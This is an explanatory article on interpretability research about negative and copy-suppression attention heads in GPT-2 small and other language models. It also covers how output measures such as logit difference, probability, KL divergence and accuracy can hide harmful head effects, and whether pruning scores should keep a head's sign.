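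Head 10.7 lowers the average loss on web text, but McDougall and colleagues found that it hurts predictions on almost as many tokens as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on most tokens but helpful on average.

IOI removes the mixture because Wang and colleagues built the sentences so that the name the negative heads lower in an intact run is nearly always right. In the formula, p is therefore close to 1. Both names appear in the text, but the negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have made it the predicted name. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with values from sentences about three other people, the negative heads attended almost equally to both names.

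Other choices of input give other signs:

| Text | Repeated token that the model favours | Right answer | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | "war" | Helps |
| IOI sentence | "Mary" | "Mary" | Hurts |
| False statement, then the same sentence unfinished | The false answer | The true answer | Helps |
| True statement, then the same sentence unfinished | The true answer | The true answer | Hurts |
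| Random tokens, repeated in the same order | The next token in the sequence | The same token | Hurts |

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts containing false statements, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model usually repeats the false answer and prefers the true one in only about 4% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Google" and lower its logit. Together they supply about 70% of the direct contributions from heads that favour the true answer. Ablating both cut the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the two heads have a positive effect of about 3.5 percentage points on that rate. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the rate to about 50%.

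The heads lower the copied answer whether it is true or false, so recognising falsehoods does not explain these results. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by putting the true answer into the first sentence. If the heads opposed only false answers, strengthening them should have done little harm. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten.

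Suppressing a false answer does not supply the true one, so it helps most when the model can copy the true answer from the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the true answer. With the attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these cases, but in only 23% of the others.

Tests on repeated random tokens link copy suppression to an earlier finding, anti-induction. An induction head completes a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described heads that lower it instead. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and found, across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, that heads with strong anti-induction on random tokens also tended to oppose the right name on IOI. The correlation covers only heads that do both to some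 degree. Head 10.7 ranks first in GPT-2 small on both measures. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the head's behaviour on IOI cannot be specific to that task.

### Entropy and calibration

If head 10.7 curbs overconfidence, it should make the model's predictions less concentrated. McDougall and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. They compared the entropy of the final predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads reduce entropy. Head 10.7 increases it the most, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also increase it noticeably.

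A flatter distribution is an improvement only if the model was too confident before, so the researchers also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, tokens given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Their overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads raise the score, and head 10.7 lowers it the most.

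McDougall and colleagues contradict this result when they write that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. One of the two directions must be wrong, so the calibration result supports the hedging idea less strongly than the entropy result does. The researchers also caution that better calibration may be a side effect of copy suppression and not the reason the head formed.

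### Three theories of why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative explanations. The first develops the hedging conjecture. Once a prediction is nearly certain, more confidence barely lowers the loss if the prediction is right but raises it a lot if the prediction is wrong, so training would favour a component that limits confidence. The main evidence for this explanation is the entropy and calibration measurements.

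Negative heads may instead correct naive copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely than usual to appear again, so early layers may learn to predict repetition too readily, for example by completing "love and" with "love". Negative heads would then form to reduce this excess copying. This overlaps with the hedging theory, because a model that copies too readily is overconfident about copied tokens. The theories differ on when the heads should form during training. Heads that correct copying should form at the same time as the copying behavior or after it.

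The last theory concerns models that use the same matrix for input and output, as GPT-2 small does. In these models, a token's own vector tends to favour the same token as the next one, and a negative head could counteract this. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in models with a shared matrix, which supports the theory. But they also found weaker ones in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation. These Pythia models were also trained without dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't necessary for negative heads to form.

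The exceptions among function words do not favor one theory over the other. Words like "of" are no more likely to appear again after appearing once, so they need no correction for copying. Their output vectors are also small, which probably makes the model predict them less confidently and limits the self-repetition that a shared matrix causes.

More direct evidence comes from models partway through training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters as they learned IOI. All three first went through a phase of preferring the wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model chose the right name over the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout this period.

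Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to select the heads responsible and another to test them. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, so each group of heads had a negative effect. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name. These heads hurt performance by copying "John", whereas head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does so by suppressing "Mary".

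The head that later suppresses "John" was almost inactive at this stage. In the smallest model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. By then its effect was +2.66, the largest of any head. Dahiya and Blondin moved the head's final weights into the early model. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the larger models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

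Copying came before suppression in all three models, as the naive copying theory predicts. Two GPT-2 models from a separate project showed a similar order, in that repetition already did harm at step 1,500, when the future suppressing heads still had almost no effect. But the order alone does not show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. They suggest that suppression may be useful only once copying exists, or that the training data determine the order. They also did not test whether their suppressing heads respond to an earlier prediction, which is the second step of copy suppression in GPT-2 small.

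Suppression can also develop without a copying head in an earlier layer to correct. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the copying head and the suppressing head work in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. During training, one head copied a shrinking range of tokens and then switched to suppression, which slightly adjusted the effect of the dominant copying head. This fits calibration better than correction of an earlier mistake, but sorting lists is very different from predicting text.

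### Other models

The detailed account of copy suppression is still based on GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found signs of it in other models but did not work out the mechanism there. Studies published from 2024 to 2026 describe suppression in larger models, but without a comparable analysis of the weights. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that copy suppression heads emerge at similar points in training in models of different sizes, which suggests that they are not specific to one model.

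McDougall and colleagues repeated, in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, the test of whether a head attends to the token that the model predicts. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly oppose the right name on IOI.

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative head that helps on IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, as 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. But 19.1 attends to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so it lowers the wrong name, and it makes the largest direct contribution of any head in favour of the right answer. So even within IOI, whether a suppressing head helps or hurts depends on which name it attends to.

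Merullo and colleagues then tested the same head on Colored Objects, a task that gives one solved example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. It gave most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which often indicates that a head is idle, and typically less than 5% to the colours. Its small average effect is therefore probably due to inactivity rather than to large effects that cancel.

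The researchers then forced the head to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 78.1%. They steered three other heads in the same way, whose output normally signals what the name movers should ignore, and this brought accuracy to 93.7% without introducing any new errors. These results show that a head with almost no measured effect on a task can have a large one if its attention changes. The method is not a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers in advance.

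The largest model with fairly direct evidence of copy suppression is Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues identified three heads that oppose a false answer in the text. Strengthening these heads' attention to that answer raised the rate of true answers from 30% to about 50%. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the text, strengthening the heads tenfold reduced correct completions to below 70%, as it did in GPT-2 small. The model mostly produced "the" or "also" instead.

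Evidence from newer models is more mixed. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B and found much less specialised heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, where a model must avoid repeating those it has already given. Most heads in the models it covers both promote and suppress tokens, and heads that promote more also tend to suppress more. If that holds widely, heads as specialised as 10.7 may be unusual.

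*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports another kind of suppression in Google's Gemma 3 models. When a prompt contains a negation, selected heads help suppress the answer the model would have given without it. In the four-billion-parameter version, replacing the outputs of five of these heads with their outputs from the prompt without the negation undid 29.5% of the shift between the original and the new answer, compared with 12.0% for random heads. The experiment does not test whether these heads also suppress copying in general.

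Campregher and colleagues also found heads in Pythia-6.9B that favour the false answer for some kinds of question and the true answer for others. Heads 18.10 and 24.5 both do this strongly. Their average contributions to the logit difference (false answer minus true answer) are only 0.00 and 0.03, so a search by signed mean would miss them. For head 24.5, the standard deviation across prompts is 0.78. If its contributions are roughly normally distributed, their average absolute size is about 0.62, or about twenty times the signed mean.

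## Which output measures can show that a head hurts?

Some output measures do not record the direction of a head's effect, so the sign can be lost before any averaging. Suppose ablating a head raises the probability of "Mary" in an IOI sentence from 0.6 to 0.8. The head was hurting performance, and the logit difference, probability and log probability all reflect this. Accuracy does not change, because "Mary" was already the model's first choice. KL divergence is positive, but it would also be positive if the ablation had made "Mary" less likely.

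| Measure | What it records | Sign of the head effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of the right answer minus that of one wrong answer | Kept |
| Log-probability | Logarithm of the right answer's probability (the negative of the loss) | Kept, but effects shrink when the model is nearly certain and right |
| Probability | Probability of the right answer | Kept, but effects shrink near 0 and near 1 |
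| Accuracy | Whether the model's first choice is right | Kept only where the answer flips |
| KL divergence | Distance between the predictions with and without the head | Lost |

### Probability near zero and one

With only two candidate answers, the probability of the right one follows from the logit difference:

**probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference)).**

A logit difference of −3 gives a probability of 0.047. If the logit difference falls by 1, the probability drops to 0.018, a change of −0.029. If it rises by 1, the probability rises to 0.119, a change of +0.072. The two changes in logit difference are the same size, but the helpful one changes the probability more than twice as much. No fall in the logit difference, however large, can lower the probability by more than 0.047.

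Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that probability can overlook negative heads, which hurt performance. As in Nanda's attribution patching, they insert a head's output from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, where the model no longer favours the original answer. A head that helps therefore raises the probability of that answer, and a harmful head lowers it. If the answer has a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, a harmful head can score no lower than −0.03, because probability cannot fall below zero.

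Zhang and Nanda compared logit difference and probability on GPT-2 small with 500 IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. When they corrupted the prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the logit difference detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability missed 11.10. That head's effect was −0.022, and the cutoff was −0.027, close to the lowest possible value. When they added random noise to the model's encoding of the second "John", "Mary" still had a probability of 0.13 and both measures detected both heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while the logit difference still revealed both.

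In ordinary ablation, as in patching, probability can make a head that helps and hurts equally look helpful, but at the other end of the scale. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of +3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953. Removing a head that lowers the logit difference by 1 raises the probability to 0.982, so the head effect is −0.029. Removing a head that raises it by 1 lowers the probability to 0.881, an effect of +0.072. A head that helps by 1 on half of such inputs and hurts by 1 on the other half has a signed mean of 0 in logit difference but +0.021 in probability. Patching into a run that starts at a logit difference of −3 gives the same signed means.

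Log-probability fixes the problem only at the lower end, where the right answer is unlikely. From a logit difference of −3, a fall or rise of 1 changes the log-probability by similar amounts, −0.97 or +0.92. From +3, the changes are only −0.078 and +0.030. This low sensitivity is a flaw when the aim is to find every head that opposes an answer, but not when the aim is to find heads that raise the loss, because opposing a nearly certain right answer raises the loss only slightly.

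### Blind spots of the logit difference

The logit difference has no floor or ceiling, and when measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes it as standard in activation patching. But it compares only two tokens. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%. An ablation that lowers only these two logits, each by 2, cuts "Mary" to about 12%, yet the head effect by this measure is 0. Missing such a change is useful on IOI, where the aim is to ignore heads that promote every name, but it would be a serious omission in a study of the head's effect on ordinary text.

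The logit difference can also change solely because the wrong answer's logit changes. A head that lowers the logit of the wrong answer "John", like head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium, is credited in the same way as one that raises the logit of the right answer "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

They also warn about patches that damage the model. Damage tends to flatten the predictions, which pulls the logit difference towards zero. In a corrupted run, the model probably favours the wrong answer, so damage from a patch can look like an improvement. The same applies to ablation on prompts that the intact model gets wrong. If breaking the model moves the logit difference from −3 to −1, the head effect is −2 and the head appears to hurt. If the right answer's log-probability also fell, that would suggest damage instead.

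Rescaling can reverse the sign of an effect. Zhang and Nanda divide each patching effect by the gap in logit difference between the original and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. If the gap is negative on some prompt, dividing by it makes a harmful effect look helpful. With a gap of −1, an effect of −0.5 becomes +0.5. Dividing the average effect by the average gap avoids this as long as the average gap is positive.

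### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the model's whole output with and without the head. If p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability after ablation, then

**KL divergence = the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q).**

The KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the intact model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. The head was hurting if ablation raises the right answer's probability to 0.73 and helping if ablation lowers it to 0.27, but the KL divergence is 0.12 in both cases. Using the negative KL divergence as the score does not restore the sign, because the intact model would score 0 and no ablation could score higher, so no head could appear to hurt.

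In compressed models, KL divergence can fail to show whether a change helped or hurt. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B whose weights had been rounded to save memory. Over all 28, versions with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, that correlation was 0.00, although KL divergence still tracked how many answers had changed between right and wrong (a correlation of 0.94). Large distortions mostly hurt performance, but small ones can help or hurt. Ablating one head is usually a small distortion too, so KL divergence is probably a poor guide to whether a head helps, although the paper did not test heads.

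Mean KL divergence also differs from the mean absolute effect A because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in logits, as Felicio (2026) explains in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Suppose one head shifts the logit difference by 1 on a tenth of inputs and another shifts it by 0.1 on all of them. Both have A = 0.1, but if the two answers start out equally likely, the first head's mean KL divergence is about ten times the second's, because squaring gives more weight to large effects.

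The measure's lack of a sign is useful for judging how much of a head's behaviour an explanation covers. Any difference between the original predictions and those the explanation reproduces counts as an error, whichever answer it favours. Errors in opposite directions add up, whereas they can cancel in a signed average of the loss, so a value of zero means that the explanation reproduces the predictions exactly. McDougall and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason when they calculated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the effect of head 10.7.

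KL divergence is insensitive to changes in the probability of unlikely tokens, so it can miss a head's effect on the loss. If ablating a head halves the right token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the loss on that token rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00002.

Some patching studies report a change in KL divergence, which can be negative. Zhang and Nanda measure how much closer a patch brings the predictions to those on the original prompt, so a negative value means the patch moved them further away. This can indicate harm on IOI because GPT-2 small is nearly always right on that task, but where the original prediction is wrong, moving away from it may be an improvement. Using this measure, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads when they changed the second "John" to "Mary". When they instead changed the first mention of each name to a random name, they detected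 both heads with the logit difference but neither with KL divergence.

A change in KL divergence can be negative, but the divergence itself cannot, so a negative divergence is a rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that the standard formulas in PyTorch, a widely used software library, lose accuracy when two distributions are very similar. The errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores for connections in their GPT-2 circuit analyses. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, does not correct the many wrong values that are positive. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all the errors by rewriting the formulas.

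### Accuracy and flipped answers

When the output measure is accuracy, a head's effect on one question is +1 if ablating it makes a right answer wrong, −1 if ablating it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. A head that lowers the logit difference by 1 on every question has no measured effect if ablating it flips no answers, while a head with a small effect on the logit difference can score +1 or −1 if it happens to push the model over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for finding components and consider accuracy better suited to checking an already proposed circuit.

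Flips in opposite directions also cancel. The table shows four invented heads on a test of 200 questions, of which the intact model answers 120 correctly.

| Head | Answers broken by ablation | Answers repaired | Accuracy after ablation | M | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 54% | +0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | 54% | +0.06 | 0.54 |

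Papers that use accuracy should report both counts. Dividing each count by the number of questions gives the mean help and the mean harm, which are the per-direction averages for accuracy. The counts also show how strong the evidence is that a head helps or hurts. Heads 3 and 4 change accuracy by the same amount, but if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as head 3's would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as head 4's nearly 30% of the time.

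Cancellation on this scale occurs when people compress models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing a model's weights or activations at lower precision. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Removing whole layers or individual weights gave similar results. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would increase the number of flips on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

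A random disturbance to a model can repair about as many answers as it breaks, even though most questions have several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues found that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stored at four bits per weight, 5.0% of right answers changed on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. Enough of those wrong answers became right to roughly offset the losses. The same could happen when a head is ablated, so a few repaired answers are not evidence that the head specifically pushes the model away from right answers.

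### Negative heads in automated circuit discovery

The choice of measure also affects which heads an automatic search can find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

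Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC with the logit difference, removing a connection unless its removal lowered the logit difference by more than the threshold. On IOI, this version did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because cutting off a head that opposes the right answer raises the logit difference, so ACDC always removes the connection. Some of the small circuits it found also overshot the full model, with logit differences above 15 compared with the model's 4.11 on the same task.

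A search that uses KL divergence can keep negative heads, because removing them changes the predictions. But it doesn't favor them over other components with equally small effects. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but missed the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. Both appeared when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398. The circuit then had 443 of the model's 32,923 connections and included many heads that were not in the hand-built circuit.

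Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried, whereas Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect negative heads. These results are compatible because the two studies used the logit difference differently. Zhang and Nanda measured each head and looked for large effects of either sign. ACDC discarded every connection whose removal improved the score, so its search rule removed the information about negative heads that the logit difference had provided.

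One remedy is to keep any connection whose removal changes the logit difference by more than the threshold in either direction. Conmy and colleagues also tried this, but it matched the hand-built IOI circuit less well than KL divergence or the ordinary logit difference rule did.

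## Should a pruning score keep the sign of a head's effect?

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Heads with the lowest pruning scores go first. Pruning by signed scores starts with the most harmful heads, while pruning by absolute values starts with the heads that have the least effect and keeps those that do a lot of harm. Absolute values seem safer for removing many heads at once, although the evidence for attention heads is indirect. The score needs to keep the sign if the aim is to improve the model by removing harmful heads.

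### The gradient score of 2019

Michel and colleagues first zeroed heads one at a time in a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only 8 of these removals significantly changed BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, and four of them raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points from a base of 36.05. With 96 tests at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so most of the eight effects are probably real.

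To rank heads for pruning, the researchers gave each head a gate, ξ, that multiplies its output. A gate of 1 leaves the head intact and a gate of 0 removes it. Their score is

**importance = average over inputs of |∂loss/∂ξ|, measured at ξ = 1.**

The derivative is how fast the loss on one input changes as the head's output grows. It equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss. This is the attribution score for zero ablation with its sign flipped. The importance score is therefore a gradient-based estimate of A, the mean absolute effect. Scoring every head takes only one forward and one backward pass per input. Michel and colleagues also divided the scores in each layer by the square root of the sum of their squares.

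"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" describes the absolute value in its pruning score as "crucial", because strongly positive and strongly negative contributions from different inputs would otherwise cancel. The paper gives no results for the same score without the absolute value.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model without noticeable loss, and 40% from BERT, an early Google language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply beyond those levels. Ranking the heads by the signed effects of single ablations gave worse results, even though they had measured those effects on the same data they used to judge the pruned models.

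### Why the signed gradient vanishes at the end of training

There is a mathematical reason to distrust the signed version of this score. A head's output passes through a set of output weights before it joins the residual stream, so halving the output has the same effect as halving those weights. The derivative with respect to the gate is therefore

**∂loss/∂ξ = sum over the head's output weights of w × ∂loss/∂w.**

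This holds on every input, so it also holds on average. If training reaches a stationary point, where the average gradient of the loss is zero for every weight, the right-hand side also averages to zero. The signed mean is then zero for every head, whether vital, harmful or idle.

Suppose a head has two output weights, 2 and −1. On one input their gradients are 0.3 and −0.2, so the gate derivative is (2)(0.3) + (−1)(−0.2) = 0.8. On another input the gradients are −0.3 and 0.2, so the derivative is −0.8. Each weight's gradient and the gate derivative average zero over the two inputs, but the derivative's mean absolute value is 0.8.

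Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training runs include, changes the signed mean but doesn't make it a good pruning score. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, training settles where the average gradient of the loss for each weight is −λw. The average gate derivative is then −λ times the sum of the head's squared output weights. This is negative for every head with nonzero output weights, so strengthening any of them slightly would lower the loss. A signed ranking would therefore count all heads as helpful and order them by the size of their output weights.

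*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) makes a related argument about feature maps, the outputs of individual filters in an image network. Molchanov and colleagues multiply a feature map's activation by its gradient and note that the average of this product tends to zero after enough training. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, therefore ignores the gradient and uses the curvature of the loss. Molchanov and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the product on each example. If the product is normally distributed around zero, its mean absolute value is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, as with the noise floor. Their paper and the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) both describe the mean absolute value as proportional to the variance, but it is proportional to the standard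 deviation.

The spread here can come from real differences between inputs, unlike measurement noise. On the training data of a fully trained model, Michel and colleagues' score mostly measures how much a head's gradient varies from input to input. The consistency ratio |M|/A calculated from these gradients would be close to zero for every head, so it would not distinguish a reliable head from an erratic one.

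The derivation applies only to the training data, and only to the extent that training has reached a stationary point. On a narrow task such as IOI, the average gradient need not be zero, because a change that helps on IOI sentences may hurt elsewhere. Signed gradients can therefore identify harmful heads on such a task. Michel and colleagues scored BERT's heads on its training data, where the argument is strongest, but scored the translation model's heads on separate test sets.

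Removing a head is also a much larger change than the small one a gradient describes. Suppose the average loss is 2 + 0.5 × (ξ − 1)², where ξ is the head's gate. At ξ = 1 the derivative is zero, but setting the gate to 0 raises the loss from 2 to 2.5. The head helps, and the signed mean of measured ablation effects would be +0.5. The derivation is therefore an argument against averaging signed gradients, but it doesn't settle whether to average signed ablation effects.

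Finally, the gate describes zero ablation. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) estimates how much the loss changes when parts of a network are replaced with constants or with functions of the remaining parts. The first-order term of the estimate is the product of the gradient and the change in output, averaged over inputs. To recover an existing pruning method that ignores this term, Asiaee assumes that the gradient is zero on every input. An average gradient of zero would not be enough in general, because the change in output also varies between inputs and may be correlated with the gradient.

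### Shapley values

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) pruned heads to improve a model rather than shrink it. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, only on English examples of each task. Such models often do worse in a given language as training covers more languages. Held and Yang suspected that some heads specialise in patterns from certain languages and add noise in others. They used a signed score to find these heads because the loss is sensitive to both helpful and harmful heads, so the size of a gradient does not distinguish between them.

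The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Imagine starting with no heads and adding them in a random order. Each head gets credit for the change in accuracy when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

**Shapley value of h = average over orders of (accuracy with h and the heads before it − accuracy with only the heads before it).**

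For example, suppose a model with two heads, A and B, is 50% accurate with neither head, 70% with only A, 40% with only B and 65% with both. If A joins first, A gets +20 points and B gets −5. If B joins first, B gets −10 and A gets +25. The Shapley values are +22.5 for A and −7.5 for B, which add up to the 15 points that the heads contribute together. The ordinary head effects are +25 for A and −5 for B.

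Exact values for 144 heads would require testing 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, so Held and Yang sampled random orders. They used only the part of each order where at least half of the heads were present, which makes the values describe a head's role in a mostly intact model. They also stopped sampling a head once they were confident that it was not harmful. For t samples with standard deviation σ, their margin of error is

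**margin = σ × √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t.**

Held and Yang set R, the assumed range of the values, to 1 and δ, the allowed chance of error, to 0.1. With these settings, if σ is 0.02, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points after 1,000 samples and 0.15 points after 10,000. They removed a head only if its average plus the margin was below zero.

The margin covers the random choice of orders but not the choice of the 512 examples used to measure accuracy, so a head that is reliably harmful on those examples may be harmless on others. Held and Yang therefore judged the pruned models on separate test sets for two tasks. These were XNLI, which asks in 15 languages whether one sentence follows from another, and labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 13 languages. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random, and again by Michel and colleagues' gradient score.

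| Heads removed | XNLI accuracy, average change over 15 languages | Chinese word-labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% |
| Random heads | −3.5 points | 55.3% |
| Heads with the lowest gradient scores | +0.4 points | 48.9% |
| Heads with negative Shapley values | +1.6 points | 62.6% |

On XNLI, Held and Yang removed four to nine heads per language and gained 1.59 points on average. Their method and the gradient score both raised accuracy in Chinese from 73.5% to 77.2%, but the gradient score lowered accuracy in Greek by 2.6 points. On word labelling, seven of the 13 languages had no heads with negative values, so nothing changed for them. Chinese gained the most, going from 50.2% to 62.6% after 18 heads were removed. But removing 18 random heads achieved about 40% of that gain, so part of the improvement did not depend on which heads were removed.

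Head 5 of layer 6 has a positive Shapley value on XNLI in Swahili and a strongly negative one in each of the 14 other languages. In one Swahili example, it links the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it captures an infrequent Swahili pattern and mostly adds noise elsewhere. A single signed average over all 15 languages would probably rate this head as harmful, and pruning it would lose its benefit in Swahili. An absolute score could keep it in the 14 languages where it hurts performance. Held and Yang avoided both problems by scoring each language separately.

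The advantage of Shapley values was smaller when Held and Yang went on removing heads. Accuracy on XNLI stayed above that of the intact model for the first six removals, and the lead over the gradient score reached 12.2 points with 44% of the model's capacity left, but the lead averaged only 0.6 points over all levels of pruning. Shapley values from plain random sampling, without the two shortcuts, did about a point worse than the gradient score. A signed score can therefore do worse than an unsigned one, depending on how one estimates it. Even with the shortcuts, the Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score, or several days on one graphics processor.

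### Isolating the effect of the sign

Michel and colleagues got better results without the sign, and Held and Yang got better results with it, but neither comparison changed only the sign. Michel and colleagues' unsigned score used gradients of the loss and was rescaled by layer, while their signed score was the raw change in BLEU or accuracy when a head was removed completely. The rescaling alone could matter a great deal, since in one network it raised the rank correlation between Molchanov and colleagues' gradient score and the measured effects of removal from 0.14 to 0.73.

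Held and Yang compared the gradient of the loss in the intact model with changes in accuracy across many partly pruned models. Their signed score might have done better because it captured how heads interact, rather than because it kept the sign. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) also compares scores that differ in much more than sign. It reports that ranking BERT's heads by the change in accuracy works much worse than ranking them by an attribution score. The attribution score uses only the largest value for each example, so it does not count strongly negative values as important, but it was still competitive with Michel and colleagues' score. With only 10% of the heads left, it kept accuracy at about 60% on one task, against about 40% with theirs. A score can therefore give good pruning results without using absolute values.

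A clean test would measure every head's effect on every input once, then rank the heads by M, |M| and A from the same measurements. Molchanov and colleagues ran a similar test on image features instead of attention heads. They fine-tuned VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps, to recognise 200 species of birds. They removed each feature map on its own and recorded the change in loss. One ranking kept the sign of this change, so the feature maps that hurt performance most came first, and the other used its absolute value. They then removed feature maps in each order without retraining the network or updating the rankings.

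Accuracy on the training images stayed higher with the absolute ranking, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that removing feature maps with large effects destabilises the network even when each removal alone would lower the loss. The experiment takes the absolute value after averaging over the dataset, so it compares M with |M| and does not test Michel and colleagues' claim that opposing effects on different inputs must not cancel.

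Harmful parts of a network can become useful once others are removed. Suppose the ideal sum of a network's parts is 10, the loss is the squared distance from 10, and the actual sum is 11. Three of the parts each contribute 1. Removing any one of them lowers the loss from 1 to 0, so each has a signed effect of −1. Removing two brings the loss back to 1, and removing all three raises it to 4. Pruning by signed effect removes all three first. Pruning by absolute effect keeps them longer but misses the gain from removing one. Together, the three parts lower the loss from 4 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of +1.

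*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) reports this pattern in a small image network. The first layer had 200 parameters, many of which appeared harmful when tested individually. Removing the two that appeared most harmful lowered the loss throughout training. Removing ten together could raise it, sometimes by more than removing ten at random. Recalculating the effects after every few removals might prevent this, but the paper did not test it.

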